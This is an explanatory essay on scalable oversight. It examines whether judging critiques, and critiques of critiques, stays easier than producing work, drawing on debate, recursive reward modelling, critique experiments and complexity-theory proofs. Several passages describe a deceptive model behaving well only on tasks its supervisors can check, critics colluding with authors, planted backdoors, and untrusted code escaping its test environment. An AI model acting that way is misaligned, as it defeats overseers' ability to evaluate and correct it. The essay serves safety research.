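# Does verification keep getting easier at each higher level of critique?

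## The claim that judging a critique is easier than writing one

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully assess. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal as finding protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker party may be a person or, in an experiment, a small language model standing in for one. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), scalable oversight is needed when an AI agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise.

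Training depends on such supervision too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* identifies the method's weakness as its assumption that people can accurately evaluate what the system does. People reviewing a large program or a long text can easily overlook some of its mistakes. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that a model trained on their ratings may learn to write things that look good but contain errors people systematically miss.

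One proposed remedy is to have a second AI system criticise the work, so that the person judges the criticism instead. If the criticism is also too hard to judge, a third system can criticise the criticism, and so on. This helps only if each added level makes the person's task easier.

Generation means producing a piece of work, such as an answer, a proof or a program, and verification means deciding whether a given piece of work is correct. A critique is a written assessment that gives a verdict and the reasons for it, and its order is the number of levels it is above the work. Suppose a model writes a proof. A first-order critique (C1) might be the objection that step 17 divides by a quantity that could be zero. A second-order critique (C2) assesses that objection, and might be the reply that step 9 already showed the quantity to be positive. A third-order critique (C3) assesses the reply,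 perhaps by pointing out that step 9 rules out only negative values. The judge, who is the person or model whose verdict is final, then has to decide only what step 9 proves.

### Why checking might be easier than producing

The intuition has a formal counterpart in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponential time with known methods, but a computer can check a proposed trip quickly.

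Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP≠VNP, which concerns circuits that only add and multiply. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered this problem a warm-up for the main one since the late 1970s. Anthropic's model Claude found its proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check the reasoning. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) wrote that no mathematician had yet gone through the whole proof by hand. So a program is already checking work of this difficulty when it is written as a formal proof, but essays and research plans don't lend themselves to such checking,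 so someone has to judge them.

The hope is that judging stays easier than producing in those cases as well. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022, OpenAI) gives everyday evidence that it does. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. The most informative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total, yet separate review committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77 percent of the time.

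That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time by chance. The committees may also agree and both be wrong, if they overlook the same flaw.

The principle has clear exceptions, some of which Leike lists. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that a string of data is an encrypted dog. Yes-or-no questions are a more troublesome exception, which Leike and colleagues pointed out in 2018. Someone checking a bare "yes" usually has to work out the answer. Leike and colleagues therefore ask for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. Critiques have the same problem, since a critic that reports only "no flaws found" has given something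 very close to a bare "yes".

### From debate to critiques of critiques

The recursive form of the idea goes back at least to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). *AI safety via debate* starts with tasks a person can do, moves to tasks a person can judge but not do, and then to answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice without help. A system could point out those flaws, but a person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. Somebody then has to point out the flaws in that criticism, and this second criticism can have flaws of its own.

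"AI safety via debate" proposes that two AI systems argue in short alternating statements, after which a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. In one example, the debaters are asked where to go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because the judge could change sides at every turn, the debate continues even if the judge feels sure. It ends when one debater gives up because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

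Irving and colleagues base the proposal on a single claim, that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, although they prove theorems about what an idealised debate could achieve. They also assume, almost in passing, that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. To save human time, they suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, and they argue from this assumption that the model need not be as capable as the debaters.

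In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed later in 2018, people judge the work itself. They first train an assistant on a task simple enough for them to evaluate alone. The assistant then helps them evaluate a harder task, they train a more capable assistant on that task, and the cycle repeats. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for instance, a person might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The procedure can scale only if each assistant's task is simpler than the task it helps to evaluate. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

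OpenAI ran an experiment on the first level of this claim. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and they treated deciding whether a critique is valid as a separate task. They stated their key assumption, that evaluating the assistance must be simpler than evaluating the work, and gave the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one.

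People who saw eight model-written critiques of each model-written summary found about 50 percent more flaws than people who saw none. In summaries where human writers had deliberately hidden a flaw, the critiques raised the share of hidden flaws that people found from 27 to 45 percent. But OpenAI notes that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, so the experiment did not test work where people would depend on the model's critiques.

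Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. OpenAI's account of the same line of work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people who reviewed code with the critic's help outperformed people without it 60 percent of the time.

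All of these experiments used first-order critiques (C1). In an appendix that compares oversight with complexity theory, Saunders and colleagues described the next level: train a model to critique critiques (C2), and ask people to evaluate those second-order critiques. In 2025 researchers turned that suggestion into two hypotheses. The first is that critiquing a critique can be easier than writing the original critique, because a critique is itself generated, so whatever makes verification easier than generation should apply to it as well. The second is that this relation holds recursively, so that a C3 would be easier to produce than a C2, and a C2 easier than a C1. People who could not assess an answer directly could then move up to a level they could assess. The accompanying experiments were more encouraging for human judges than for language models.

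The first hypothesis is worded with "can be", so a single favourable kind of task would satisfy it. The recursive hypothesis is much stronger, but even if it is true, people may not be able to reach a level they can handle, because difficulty could fall at every level and still settle above what the judge can manage.

Supervising work that people cannot understand remains an open problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) writes that people can still read and understand what current models produce, and that many current methods will no longer work the same way once they can't. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress.

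### Objections and all-clears

A critique can be an objection, which reports a specific flaw, or an all-clear, which reports that there is no flaw. Suppose a 200-step proof has a flaw in step 17. If the critic objects to that step, the judge can reject the proof after checking only whether step 17 follows from the earlier steps. If the critic gives an all-clear instead, the judge has no particular step to check and must either recheck all 200 or trust the critic.

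Spot checks are a poor compromise, because a judge who picks 20 of the 200 steps at random has only a one in ten chance of including step 17. To have a 95 percent chance, the judge would need to check 190 steps.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) makes the same point about software. If an assistant names the input that triggers a bug and the line responsible, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than they could have found it. But the assistant may have missed other bugs, and its output doesn't show how many.

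An objection saves this much work only when it is right. Suppose the critic had named step 30, which is sound. The judge checks it and learns only that one step out of 200 holds. To accept the proof then, the judge has to assume that the critic would have named a real flaw if there had been one. Saunders and colleagues describe a simple two-step debate that relies on this assumption, since the judge accepts an answer if and only if the critique of it is not helpful. That rule is sensible if the critic is skilled and trying hard to find flaws, but it leads the judge to accept bad work if the critic is weak or cooperates with whoever wrote the proof.

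Second-order critiques have the same problem. If a C2 disputes the objection to step 17, the judge still only has to check step 17 (and perhaps the earlier step that the C2 cites). To dispute an all-clear with a reason the judge can check, a C2 has to name step 17 itself, which the C1 should have done. If a C2 endorses an all-clear, the judge has two approvals but still hasn't checked any of the 200 steps.

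### What "easier" can mean

Leike and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that "easier" might refer to labour, effort, the number of insights a task requires, or difficulty in the complexity-theory sense. For someone judging critiques, "easier" can mean that the judge has less work to do, is more accurate for the same effort, or is harder to fool. Separating these three meanings is useful because a new level of critique can improve one and worsen another.

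Less work is the simplest sense of "easier" to measure, either by the hours a judge spends or by the number of steps a judge reads, as in the drop from 200 steps to one. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) treats human time as one of the scarcest resources and asks how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect. But this measure is not enough on its own, because a negligent judge who approves every all-clear without reading the proof does the least work.

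Comparing accuracy at a fixed level of effort avoids that problem. If a judge has time to check 20 steps but has no critique, the chance of looking at the flawed step is 10 percent. With the objection to step 17, the judge can spend all of that time on step 17 and the steps it relies on. The summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues is evidence of this kind, because people with critiques found more of the hidden flaws and were not appreciably slower.

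Both measures can look excellent when everyone involved is honest, but whether a judge is hard to fool depends on what happens when the author or critic tries to mislead. Leike concedes in a 2022 essay that work built to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate than work with ordinary mistakes. For example, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, in a model. A reviewer who didn't know about this trick would read the training code and approve it. In the 200-step proof, a dishonest critic could report no errors and hope the judge trusts it, or it could get a correct proof rejected by attacking a sound step whose justification the judge can't follow. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about whether judging is easier when someone is trying to mislead, so evidence about saved time or honest errors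 does little to support it.

Adding levels of critique may even give a deceptive system something new to exploit. In the 2023 talk, Leike worried that a model could be better than its supervisors at identifying which tasks are beyond the level they can currently check, and could behave well on all the others.

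## Whether the argument from easier verification can be repeated at each level

The argument for moving up through critiques of critiques has five steps:

1. Verifying a piece of work is easier than generating it.
2. A critique is itself a piece of work that a person or a model generates.
3. So judging a critique is easier than writing it.
4. A judgement of a critique, written out with reasons, is a critique of the next order, so steps 2 and 3 apply to it as well, and to every order above it.
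5. So a judge who cannot assess the work can move up until the task is easy enough.

Step 2 is true by definition. Step 1 is disputed, and even if it were true, the argument would still have a gap between steps 3 and 5.

### Whether verification is easier than generation

The formal support for step 1 comes from problems such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (December 3, 2026). P versus NP was still open then, and Fortnow tells readers not to expect an AI proof soon.

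A proof that P and NP differ would not settle step 1, because it would concern how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the input, whereas a supervisor has to assess one particular piece of work. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow separates the formal conjecture from the looser idea that whatever people can check efficiently they can also compute efficiently. AI has not resolved the conjecture, but it has changed what can be done in practice. Models now find proofs as well as fill in their details, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) remarks that few real-world problems are left for which anyone would need P = NP. So the gap between producing and checking can shrink in practice even where theorists expect it to exist in principle.

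The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition behind step 1 comes from a biased sample. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. On this view, P ≠ NP shows only that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. It is easy to write such a program, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

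Several commenters on the post objected that this comparison is unfair, because the author has to produce only one program while the verifier has to deal with every possible program. A judge who receives a program too tangled to follow can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches, the judge can ask for a taller pile instead of getting a better ruler.

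Another reply is that "verifying" in NP means checking a solution together with evidence for it, and the halting program came with no evidence. In another example from the same thread, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a number is the product of two primes is hard because the verifier has to factor it. If the author also provides the two primes, the check is quick.

A reply in the thread objected that sending work back helps only if the judge notices that something is unclear, whereas an adversary searches for cases that the judge will get wrong while feeling sure. It argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The first commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including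 an error carried a death sentence, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching misconduct. This answer is reasonable for routine work, where a supervisor who catches one fraud in five can still make fraud unprofitable, but weak where a single missed flaw does irreparable damage.

The exchange then turned to critiques. The commenter who defended step 1 conceded that checking arbitrary software for security holes is much harder than writing secure software, since an attacker can hide a hole in one place and the defender has to search everywhere. But the commenter argued that a hole is easy to confirm in practice once someone points it out, which AI systems could do, and asked for an example of a real vulnerability that is hard to confirm. The reply was that people would mostly fail to notice such vulnerabilities, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that they don't exist.

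In software, a person whose explanation the judge can't follow can instead prove the point by carrying out the attack. The commenter also looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reported that lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

Humans wrote those tricks, however, and demonstrating an attack means running the code. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike notes that nobody should test code from an untrusted system by running it if it might break out of its test environment. Leike concedes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

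### Which work is cheap to check

If step 1 holds only for some tasks, it matters which ones. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how much work it takes to solve various tasks and to check the answers. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei points out that other tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but testing its benefits would take years.

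Preparation can make checking easier. A grader with an answer key can mark a competition problem in seconds, and a reviewer with good test cases does not need to read a program line by line. But someone has to prepare the key or the tests, and there is no key for a question that nobody has answered.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Verification is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is and a fast, accurate check can run on many solutions at once. If Wei is right, models will master the easily checked tasks first, and the tasks left to human supervisors will increasingly be hard to check. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a similar pattern in coding agents, for which reliable verification has become the harder problem. Any test or rubric only approximates what the user wanted, and training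 against it widens the gap.

Wei's essay example also shows that step 3 can hold when step 1 fails. Suppose an essay makes 80 factual statements and takes longer to check than it took to write. An objection that the 43rd statement gives the wrong year for a treaty would still take a minute to check. So a counterexample to step 1 doesn't show that critiques are useless, and a general argument for step 1 is little evidence about whether a particular critique will help.

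Leike believes that research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. Companies judge their employees with far less effort than the jobs take. At NeurIPS, review committees agreed 94 percent of the time on accepting the most highly rated papers, compared with 77 percent overall. Leike also argues that if evaluation were not easier, someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, because others could not tell whether the solution was any good. Every AI developer would then have to find it independently.

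This last argument does not account for how often researchers accept results without checking them. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result of complexity theory, even after seeing its authors give talks on it. Fortnow writes that a reader sometimes has to trust the authors and others who have hopefully read the paper. Such trust lets good ideas spread between honest colleagues, but it gives a supervisor no protection against an AI system that is trying to get bad work accepted. Selection by reviewers gives no protection either. A comment in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum discussion of Leike's plan to automate alignment research, warns that optimising for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

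One of Leike's own examples is a market where evaluation fails. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure the contents without laboratory equipment, and many supplements contain less of the active ingredient than is listed on the label. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) claims that most products have this problem to some degree. With Wentworth's desk and chair, for instance, looking at the screen meant holding the neck at an awkward angle. The angle wasn't noticeable at the time, and the soreness that came later took some examination to explain.

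One commenter replied that the claim was only that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. A shopper who overlooks a refrigerator's faults would still find it much harder to build a better one. This reply defends step 1 but makes it less useful for oversight. A judge who can neither build a refrigerator nor recognise a bad one will still buy the bad one, even though they may well be closer to being able to recognise it than to build one.

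Wentworth adds that, for AI risk, a single property that people can't verify can be enough to block delegation if their survival depends on it. One candidate is whether a system is strategically deceiving its overseers. Another commenter replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can verify, and that each successful check is evidence about how dangerous the system is. This evidence is useful, but it is weakest for deceptions that nobody knows how to look for.

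### From judging a critique to judging the work

Suppose that step 1 is true for some kind of work. Step 3 then means that judging a critique takes less effort than *writing* the critique. But the judge doesn't have to write the critique, and instead needs it to be easier to judge than the work itself.

Let V₀ be the effort a person needs to judge the work unaided, W₁ the effort the same person would need to write a first-order critique, and V₁ the effort they would need to judge such a critique. Step 3 gives V₁ < W₁, but the judge needs V₁ < V₀. The first inequality guarantees the second only if W₁ ≤ V₀, meaning that writing a critique takes no more effort than judging the work unaided.

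Writing a critique usually takes more work than judging the proposal, because the critique must also give reasons that someone else can follow. If a reviewer needs two hours to see that a proposal is bad and three hours to write out why, a judge might need two and a half hours to check the write-up. Step 3 would be true, but the judge would have spent half an hour more than it takes to evaluate the proposal directly.

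The argument has the same gap at every order. A C2 is useful if judging it takes less effort than judging the C1. It isn't enough that judging the C2 takes less effort than writing it. Steps 1 to 4 don't compare the effort of judging the C2 with the effort of judging the C1.

Critiques that save effort do so by narrowing what the judge has to look at. This requires a flaw that the critic can state briefly and the judge can check without going through the rest of the work. In the Facebook problem, a critic objects to a proposed group by naming two members who are not friends. The judge looks up one pair instead of 44,850, and the same lookup shows whether the objection is false. Because this problem meets the condition so fully, the judge can settle the objection without a C2 or any higher-order critique.

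Higher orders of critique become useful when a flaw is easy to state but takes some work to confirm. In the 2023 talk, Leike considers a bug that shows up only under a complicated test case. The judge can't tell whether the test case is correct, so a second assistant looks for errors in it. This works as long as the test case is simpler than the program and the next objection is simpler than the test case. If the test case is as intricate as the program, checking it is just as hard. Leike adds that the dependencies must not be circular.

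According to Leike, one level of assistance in such a hierarchy could let people supervise research whose flaws they could confirm if someone pointed them out. A second level could let them supervise research that no other research refutes, counting only refuting research that has no flaws they can evaluate. Leike did not expect each level to work as well as the one before. Asked about human institutions, Leike guessed that people evaluate less well at higher levels, and gave economic policy as an example where it is unclear whether anyone can tell which policies are good.

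A reply can also broaden the question the judge has to answer. Suppose the C1 is that a program crashes when a user uploads an empty file, and the C2 is that the crash doesn't matter because the upload feature will soon be removed. The judge could have confirmed the crash in a minute, but deciding whether it matters requires knowing the plan for the whole product.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post describes a similar reversal in everyday programming. A single step of a colleague's work is hard to judge in isolation, but the finished contribution is much easier to review than to write. Judging whether it was the right feature to build is hard again for a reviewer who doesn't know the project plan. The commenter doubts that either verification or generation is reliably easier.

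Wentworth is blunter about repetition and thinks HCH adds recursion to a process that already fails for ordinary delegation. In HCH, a model that Paul Christiano developed, a person splits a question among AI assistants, who split their parts among further assistants until each part is tiny. Other commenters dispute Wentworth's description of Christiano as someone who thinks verification is generally easy. The disagreement is largely about whether the important flaws remain visible in at least one assistant's part after the question is split.

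### Flaws that nobody can state briefly

An omission is hard to confirm because a critic can't point to a line that shows it. If a critic says that a plant's emergency plan ignores power failures, the judge has to search the whole plan to confirm it, and must also decide whether power failures are likely enough to matter. If the claim is false, it is easy to refute, since a C2 can cite the page that deals with power failures. Nothing guarantees that a critic will think of power failures in the first place. Wentworth's buyers fail because they don't know what to pay attention to, and critics with the same gap in their knowledge would miss the omission even if they critiqued everything else thoroughly.

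Judging a whole is difficult for a different reason, which is that someone can check every step of a proof and still have no intuition for it. Fortnow describes spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten proof of Håstad's switching lemma, a result about simple circuits, until every step seemed correct. When Fortnow began to present the steps, the supervisor asked instead for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow couldn't give any.

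For a proof this needn't matter, because if every step is valid, so is the conclusion. But each paragraph of a research plan can be reasonable while the plan as a whole addresses the wrong question. A reader's comment under *Alignment is not solved* adds that research requires judgement calls throughout. A model writing a new codebase makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag. A critic could challenge any one of these, but if a bias shifted each of them slightly, no single decision would be worth objecting to.

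The Facebook problem gives a formal parallel for all-clears. Listing the members is enough to show that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but there is no known kind of evidence against the existence of such a group that is short in every case. A commenter on Wentworth's first post compares this to AI plans, where seeing a plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message, even when it contains none. Another commenter asks what a supervisor gains from an AI that points out real problems if the supervisor can't trust it when it says everything is fine. The supervisor can fix each reported problem and ask again, but has no reliable way to know when to stop.

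Leike's talk suggests a partial answer, which is to test assistants on planted flaws, as in the summary experiment. Suppose one proof in five is flawed, and in these tests the critic catches 95 percent of flawed proofs and never objects to a sound one. If real flaws resemble the planted ones, the chance that a proof is flawed falls from 20 percent to about 1.2 percent when the critic raises no objection. If the critic catches only 70 percent of naturally occurring flaws, the chance is about 7 percent, and if the author can always get past the critic, it stays at 20 percent. A member of Leike's audience raised a related problem, that an evaluator might learn to detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw.

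Some questions depend on values that the judge can't articulate. One example in the discussion of Wentworth's 2024 post is choosing the refrigerator that best serves a buyer's long-term values. Even if an AI supplied a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, the buyer could check the logic and still not know whether the proof's assumptions about those values were right. A commenter replied that complexity theory doesn't apply here. It deals with how hard well-defined problems are to solve, and nobody has defined the buyer's problem.

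More orders of critique are unlikely to help with this. If the C1 is that a holiday plan is too rushed for the traveller and the C2 is that the traveller enjoys being busy, a C3 can add evidence from earlier trips, but it can't add a fact about what the traveller wants that the traveller doesn't already know. Leike hopes that machines will eventually do all the intellectual work of evaluation and leave people only to express their preferences, but admits that expressing preferences about a complicated task is very hard in itself. Leike's team guessed that its 2025 work on hard tasks without clear answers had stalled because its labelled tasks don't benefit from reasoning. If so, a critique that adds reasoning wouldn't help a judge with those tasks either.

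## Proofs that assume debaters of unlimited power

For some well-defined problems, complexity theorists can prove that each added level of critique leaves a simpler question than the last. The judge in these proofs is a program that runs in polynomial time, which is the meaning of "quickly" in the definition of P. The debaters can compute anything, however long it would take a real machine.

### How each move simplifies the question

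Two debaters, Alice and Bob, can settle some claims about numbers by choosing the numbers in turn. For example, if x, y and z must each be 0 or 1, Alice might claim that there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which x + y + z = 2. Logicians call "there is" and "for every" quantifiers, and in this claim they alternate. Alice defends the claim by picking x = 1. Bob attacks it by picking y = 0, and Alice answers with z = 1. The judge adds the three numbers, gets 2 and decides for Alice. If Alice had picked x = 0, Bob could have won by picking y = 0, because no z would then make the sum 2.

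Each move replaces a letter with a number and removes one quantifier, until only an addition is left. If we treat Alice's opening move as the work, Bob's reply is a first-order critique (C1) and Alice's answer to it is a second-order critique (C2). A similar claim with 100 letters would have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the debate would take 100 moves and the judge would still do one addition.

Irving and colleagues use this correspondence to work out what debates of different lengths can decide:

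| Moves before the judge decides | Form of the claim | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question passes a fast check | P |
| An answer | There is an x that passes the check | NP |
| An answer and a C1 | There is an x such that for every y the check passes | Σ₂P |
| An answer, a C1 and a C2 | There is an x such that for every y there is a z for which the check passes | Σ₃P |
| A number that grows with the question | One alternating quantifier for each move | PSPACE |

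The classes with a fixed number of quantifiers belong to the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, even if it needs exponential time. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE amounts to an alternating claim of this kind. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, trace the underlying mathematics to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues.

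Nobody has proved that the levels of the hierarchy differ. If P equals NP, a fast program could work out the innermost quantifier by itself, then the next one, and so on, and a debate with any fixed number of moves would decide only problems in P. Most theorists expect the levels to differ, but even then, the simpler question left after each move may not help the judge unless the debate reaches the end. After the first of 100 moves, for example, 99 quantifiers remain, and a judge who had to decide at that point would still face a question far too hard to check quickly.

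Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are in a range, in which each step narrows the disagreement. There are 18 primes from 0 to 63, but suppose Alice claims 19. Asked to split the count, she says 11 are below 32, which is true, and 8 are above, where there are really 7. Bob challenges the upper count, and Alice has to split that too. After six halvings, Alice is left claiming that 63 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 63 is 7 × 9. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take 100 halvings.

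The same method can check a long simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about only one step. For a million steps, this takes about 20 halvings.

It fails if the simulation involves chance. Suppose each step includes a coin toss and Alice reports 20 heads in a row. Such a run has a probability of about one in a million, but each toss is plausible by itself, so Bob can't point to a faulty step. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such simulations in a natural way.

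### What the debaters have to compute

These proofs make only the judge's task easy. Alice can split the prime count truthfully only if she knows how many primes each half contains, and Bob needs the same knowledge to see which half is wrong. The best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps to count the primes with up to n binary digits. For n = 100 that is about 10¹⁵ steps, while the judge does some additions and checks whether one number is prime.

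Later moves are easier for the debaters too. Splitting a range of two numbers is trivial, and the last choice in a quantifier game only requires finding one value that passes the check. In this idealised setting, a higher-order critique can be easier to write as well as to judge. But Alice's opening has to work against every possible reply, so choosing it requires solving the whole problem.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity result an analogy and don't expect practical learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE. They hope that what the models can learn, rather than what people can supervise, will limit such systems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. A real debater may know that an argument has a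 flaw and still be unable to find it.

### Checking one gate in a million

A debate with many moves may be too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* therefore introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly when the honest side plays perfectly. The count includes bits read from both the input and the debaters' writing, but the debaters can write any amount.

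The main tool is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the 2019 work at OpenAI that brought this idea into research on debate. The computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

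Suppose the input bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the circuit has four gates:

1. Gate 1 is the OR of the first two input bits.
2. Gate 2 is the AND of the last two input bits.
3. Gate 3 is the AND of gates 1 and 2.
4. Gate 4, the output, is the OR of gate 3 and the second input bit.

All four gates give 1. Alice has to argue that the output is 0, so she writes 0 for gate 4. To make that fit, she also writes 0 for gates 3 and 1. But gate 1 is the OR of two input bits, 1 and 0, so its value is 1. Bob names gate 1, and the judge reads five bits: two that identify the gate, one for the value Alice wrote and two for the gate's inputs.

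If the output is false, there is always such a gate, because the output would be right if every value followed correctly from the input. If Alice is honest and Bob names a gate anyway, the same check shows that his objection is false, so the judge doesn't need C2.

For a circuit of any size, the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. The limit is 23 bits for a circuit with 2²⁰ gates (about a million), and it rises by one bit each time the number of gates doubles.

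Alice and Bob could instead work down from the output, taking turns to choose which of a gate's two inputs to follow. If Alice says an AND gate is 0, she has to point to an input that is 0. If Bob says an OR gate is 1, he has to point to an input that is 1. This debate has one move for each gate on the circuit's longest path, and the judge reads every move and one input bit. If the circuit has 2²⁰ gates and a longest path of 1,024, the judge reads 1,025 bits. Cross-examination replaces this exchange of critiques with a single C1, and the judge reads only 23 bits, but Alice first has to write a million values.

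The judge must also read at least log n bits if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so it can lead to two different places to look next. A judge who reads 19 bits can therefore reach fewer than 2¹⁹ positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all 2²⁰ bits of an input, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, which takes at least 20 readings. Random choices barely help, since a judge who uses them and may be wrong up to a third of the time still needs to read at least log n − 3 bits.

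The main theorem is that a judge can decide a problem by reading O(log n) bits (at most a fixed multiple of log n) exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class is the same as PSPACE, except that the computer also receives an advice string of polynomial length that depends on the size of the input but not on its contents.

The proof of one direction starts with an ordinary debate whose polynomial-time judge is written as a circuit. At the end of the debate, Alice writes the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob may name one that is wrong. A new judge checks only that gate. This added level is a critique of the old judge's reasoning, and it reduces the number of bits the judge must read from polynomial to logarithmic. In the other direction, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can reach only a polynomial number of positions in the debate. The debaters can skip any rounds that the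 judge never reads, and a table of polynomial length, which serves as the advice, can list everything the judge might do.

The first level of cross-examination can save almost all the reading, but cross-examining the new judge in the same way saves nothing more. Suppose the new judge reads 23 bits and the smallest circuit for its decision has 2²³ gates. A second cross-examination would require reading 23 + 3 = 26 bits, which would make the judge's task slightly harder.

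The 23 bits also don't correspond to a fixed amount of human effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* suggests that a human judge would have to examine only a few places in a debate. But the proof assumes that everyone already knows the circuit and agrees what each gate should do, which is not true of most questions people would ask a judge. The paper leaves open whether debates between actual language models require as little reading as those in the theorem.

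Debate can reduce how much a judge has to remember, as well as how much it has to read. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, proves that a judge with a fixed amount of memory can check debates for every problem in P, using a fixed number of coin tosses. The debate describes a machine that reads its input at several positions at once. One debater reports what the machine reads at each position, while the judge secretly chooses one position to follow. If the machine reads at ten positions, 90 rounds are enough to keep the error below 1 percent. The judge needs very little memory but may have to go through the whole debate, so how easy a debate is to judge can depend on whether we measure memory or reading.

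### One prover and a judge with random questions

A judge does not need Bob if it can choose its questions at random. In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time judge exchanges messages with a single debater, called the prover. The judge must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 if the prover is honest, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. Repeating the proof enough times makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

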